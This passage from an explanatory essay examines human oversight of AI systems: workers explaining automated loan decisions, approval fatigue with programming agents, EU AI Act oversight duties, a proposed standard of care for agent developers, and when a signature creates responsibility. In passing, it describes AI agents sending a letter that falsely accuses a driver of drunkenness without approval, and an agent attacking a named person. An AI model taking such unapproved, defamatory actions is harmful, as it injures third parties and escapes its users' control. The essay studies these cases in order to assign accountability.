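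The second study also varied whether the hospital's arrangements met the tracking and tracing conditions. When they didn't, participants put more blame on the IT staff who had designed the system and the board that had commissioned it, but no less on the nurse. The effect was fairly small, explaining roughly 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings. If jurors think the same way, evidence that a nurse lacked meaningful control may help the family sue the hospital but not help the nurse much.

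### How people supervise AI at work

#### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used in their jobs. The doctors could overrule the software as a normal part of their work, but the bank employees mostly could not. An automated system approved or refused loans, and the employees told customers the result. One banker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another could not explain why one customer had got a loan when a friend in a very similar situation had not.

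Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster. The managers thought the cause should count in the customers' favour, but the system gave them few ways to record it. Lee and colleagues call workers in this position "explainers-of-record". Customers treat these workers as answerable for the decision and ask them for reasons, but the workers have none to give.

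Some workers could overrule the software but found this harder than accepting its recommendations. A recruiting director had to justify himself to his team if he rejected the system's recommendation, but not if he accepted it. He said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

The researchers chose varied workplaces and interviewed only the workers, so their study does not show how common any of this is. But a field study by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić in banking, recruitment and biotechnology found something similar, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). Employers expected workers to defend AI decisions they had not made. When workers could not keep learning from the people they dealt with, the duty to explain a decision tended to become pressure to accept it.

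#### Programmers who approve commands

Programmers usually have far more power over their AI agents. By default, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Summaries of Anthropic's data give slightly different approval rates. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports 93%, while *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) reports 97% for requests to run a single command. These rates don't show that users are careless, because a careful person would approve 97 out of 100 commands if 97 were harmless. To measure how well people supervise, we would need to know how many of the harmful commands they approve.

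Many users stop approving individual steps as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the software approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. The rate of interruptions rises from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki, which summarises the same research.

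They seem to be replacing approval with monitoring, which may well be better supervision if they keep watching. The median stretch of work lasts only 45 seconds, but the longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Programmers can also usually undo a bad change to their code, whereas Nora can't take back a letter once the removal firm has read it.

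### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The list does not include software that writes consumer complaints, such as one about a broken table.

Article 14 concerns the design of the system, so its duties fall on the developer. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must enable the people who oversee the system to:

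- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it. The law makes exceptions for some police and border work.

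The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed their planned start in August 2026, and they now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Most of the technical standards that would help companies comply are unfinished.

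Article 26 would stop a European bank from naming one of the powerless loan officers as its overseer, because overseers must have the necessary authority. But the bank could comply by appointing somebody at head office, and the loan officers would still have to explain refusals they could not change. Article 86 gives customers a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in certain important decisions. That should help the loan officers too, because the bank would need to have an explanation ready.

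Neither article expressly requires that overseers have enough time. A court could read this into "necessary support", since even a trained person with full authority can do little with four seconds per case. In practice, companies often point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*. A chart shows who was supposed to be watching, so a company could also use it to pick someone to blame.

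### Yao's Reasonable Agent standard

The AI Act leaves out most ordinary AI agents. Yao, who sorts liability cases by how the person and the AI system interacted, also proposes a standard of care with four duties for the developers of any agent. Developers need help to meet all four.

| Duty | Example | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for confirmation before high-risk acts | The agent shows the user the sponsorship contract and waits | The developer can build the request, but the operator has to read it |
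| Show uncertainty | The agent marks a legal citation as unverified and links to its source | The developer, because users cannot see what the interface leaves out |
| Check during the run | The agent verifies a source before making a claim about somebody | The developer builds the checks; the deployer or operator can set tighter limits |
| Keep a log that others can audit | A tamper-evident record of instructions, tool use and approvals | Whoever controls the system on which the agent runs |

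Programming agents already require a person's approval for many technically risky operations, such as running commands. Yao wants them to require it for legally risky acts as well. Sending a letter is technically trivial, so an agent that needs approval to delete a file might send a letter accusing a man of drunkenness without approval.

Yao argues that a user's choice of an autonomous mode does not free the developer of all responsibility. Permission to "send replies autonomously" does not cover making up defamatory claims, and the design is still defective unless the software gave specific warnings, had narrower permissions or checked again before sending them.

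Yao admits that nobody has tested the standard and that users may get used to confirmation requests. The evidence of approval fatigue makes the second problem serious. If Nora's agent asks her about a hundred harmless steps a day, she is likely to miss the one about the driver. It would be better for the agent to ask rarely, and to limit the damage from steps it takes without asking by, for instance, running them in a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools.

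#### What a log can show

Often, the company with the most to fear from a log also controls it. Yao would therefore let courts draw unfavorable conclusions about a party that controlled the records and kept them poorly. This should work well against a company, but it would have been less useful against MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator, because someone would first have had to identify the person responsible for keeping the log.

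A good log can show a lack of oversight more easily than it can show oversight. If Nora approved a 600-word letter two seconds after it appeared, she did not read it. But a ten-minute gap would not prove that she read it, because she could have left the letter open while she did something else.

Detailed logs can also reduce oversight. Ye warns that if employers treat AI use as a sign of laziness, workers have a reason to move to private tools that keep no records their employer can see.

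### Can the person defend the work?

We can find out whether a person has made a judgment her own by asking her to defend it. Ye proposes that institutions start from the judgments that matter, rather than from whether anyone used AI. For each judgment, somebody must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. In peer review, these judgments would include the assessment of a paper's novelty and weaknesses and the final recommendation. A criticism from an AI system could pass this test.

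In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML banned language models from one of its two review tracks and used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke the rule. It then rejected hundreds of submissions linked to reviews that appeared to violate the ban. The hidden prompts could show that a model was involved, but not whether the reviewer understood the review.

Many journals refuse to list an AI system as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, reasons that a chatbot cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. This policy stops people from leaving the blame with the software and ensures that readers have somebody to ask, but it does not guarantee that the human authors understand their paper.

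STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will test this more directly in 2027. Authors may use AI, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee introduced the rule because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author could still read out an AI-written script, and a video gives viewers no chance to ask questions. But an author who has to explain a proof aloud may at least notice if she doesn't understand it.

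Nora could apply the same test in a few seconds by asking, before she sends the letter, how she knows that the driver had been drinking. If her only answer is that the software wrote it, she should delete that claim.

The test is much less informative when the person could not have rejected the judgment. A bank could train its loan officers to recite convincing reasons for every refusal, and they would sound as if the decisions were their own without having any more control over them.

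### When does a signature create responsibility?

Some experts recommend naming a person accountable for every decision an AI system makes. SmarterArticles, which reports this advice from a September 2026 article by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, objects that it is much easier for a company to name someone than to divide responsibility properly.

Suppose the removal firm uses software to handle complaints. It reads Nora's letter and recommends suspending the driver, and an employee called Leila has to sign the suspension. She has ninety seconds for each case, sees a score but not the letter, and must write a justification whenever she disagrees with the recommendation. The firm can tell the driver that a human made the decision, but Leila had no way of finding out that the accusation was false. If the firm later blames her for the mistake, it is using her as a scapegoat.

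Now suppose she can read the letter, call the driver, put the case off until tomorrow and reject the recommendation without having to defend herself. To the driver, the same signature now means that somebody who could have checked the evidence found it good enough. If she signs without reading, she deserves blame for that. The firm's owner may share the blame if he knew she never read anything.

A signature can also be a way of taking responsibility in Enoch's sense. The firm's director might agree to answer for all its decisions about complaints, including mistakes she could not have caught. She is not a scapegoat if she agrees freely and has the power to change the software and the money to compensate people. An editor who takes legal responsibility for articles she did not write is in a similar position.

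Leila is harder to judge if she knows that her ninety-second review is worthless and signs anyway. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, people who take on a supervisory role have a duty to check whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this check, and later finds that his aircraft will not let him avoid a collision, may be responsible for the crash. By the same reasoning, Leila should at least have objected. But designers also have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy, and an employee who would lose her job by objecting has a fairly good excuse that the owner who set the ninety-second limit lacks.

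### Are power, time and knowledge all necessary?

To blame someone for not catching a particular mistake, we normally have to show that they had the power to stop it, the time to examine it and enough knowledge to recognise it. But someone who lacked one of these when the harm happened may still be to blame if they had given it up earlier.

**Power.** The loan officers could not change a refusal, so they are not to blame for it. They still owe customers an honest account of their position, even if it is only "I don't know why, and I can't overrule it." Formal power to intervene is not enough if using it would cost the person her job. A stop button may not be enough either, because stopping an agent halfway through a batch of letters will not bring back the ones it has already sent.

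**Time.** Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that autonomous systems can act faster than people can intervene. People then have to do most of their oversight in advance, by limiting what the system may do. Aviation already accepts this to some extent, since pilots normally defer to automatic collision avoidance in a split-second emergency. Nora's agent wrote and sent a letter by itself before she could stop it, though she could have taken as long as she liked beforehand to decide whether to let it send letters.

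A supervisor needs to know about both the case and the system. One radiologist told Lee and colleagues that he wanted the software to warn him when scan quality limited its performance. He could read the scan without this warning, but he could not tell how far to trust the software's reading. A user has an excuse if the developer concealed such limits, but not if the user ignored a clear warning, because the tracing condition covers people who could have understood the system as well as those who did.

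MJ Rathbun's operator may not have known about the attack on Scott Shambaugh at first, but once the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator knew and had the time and power to act.
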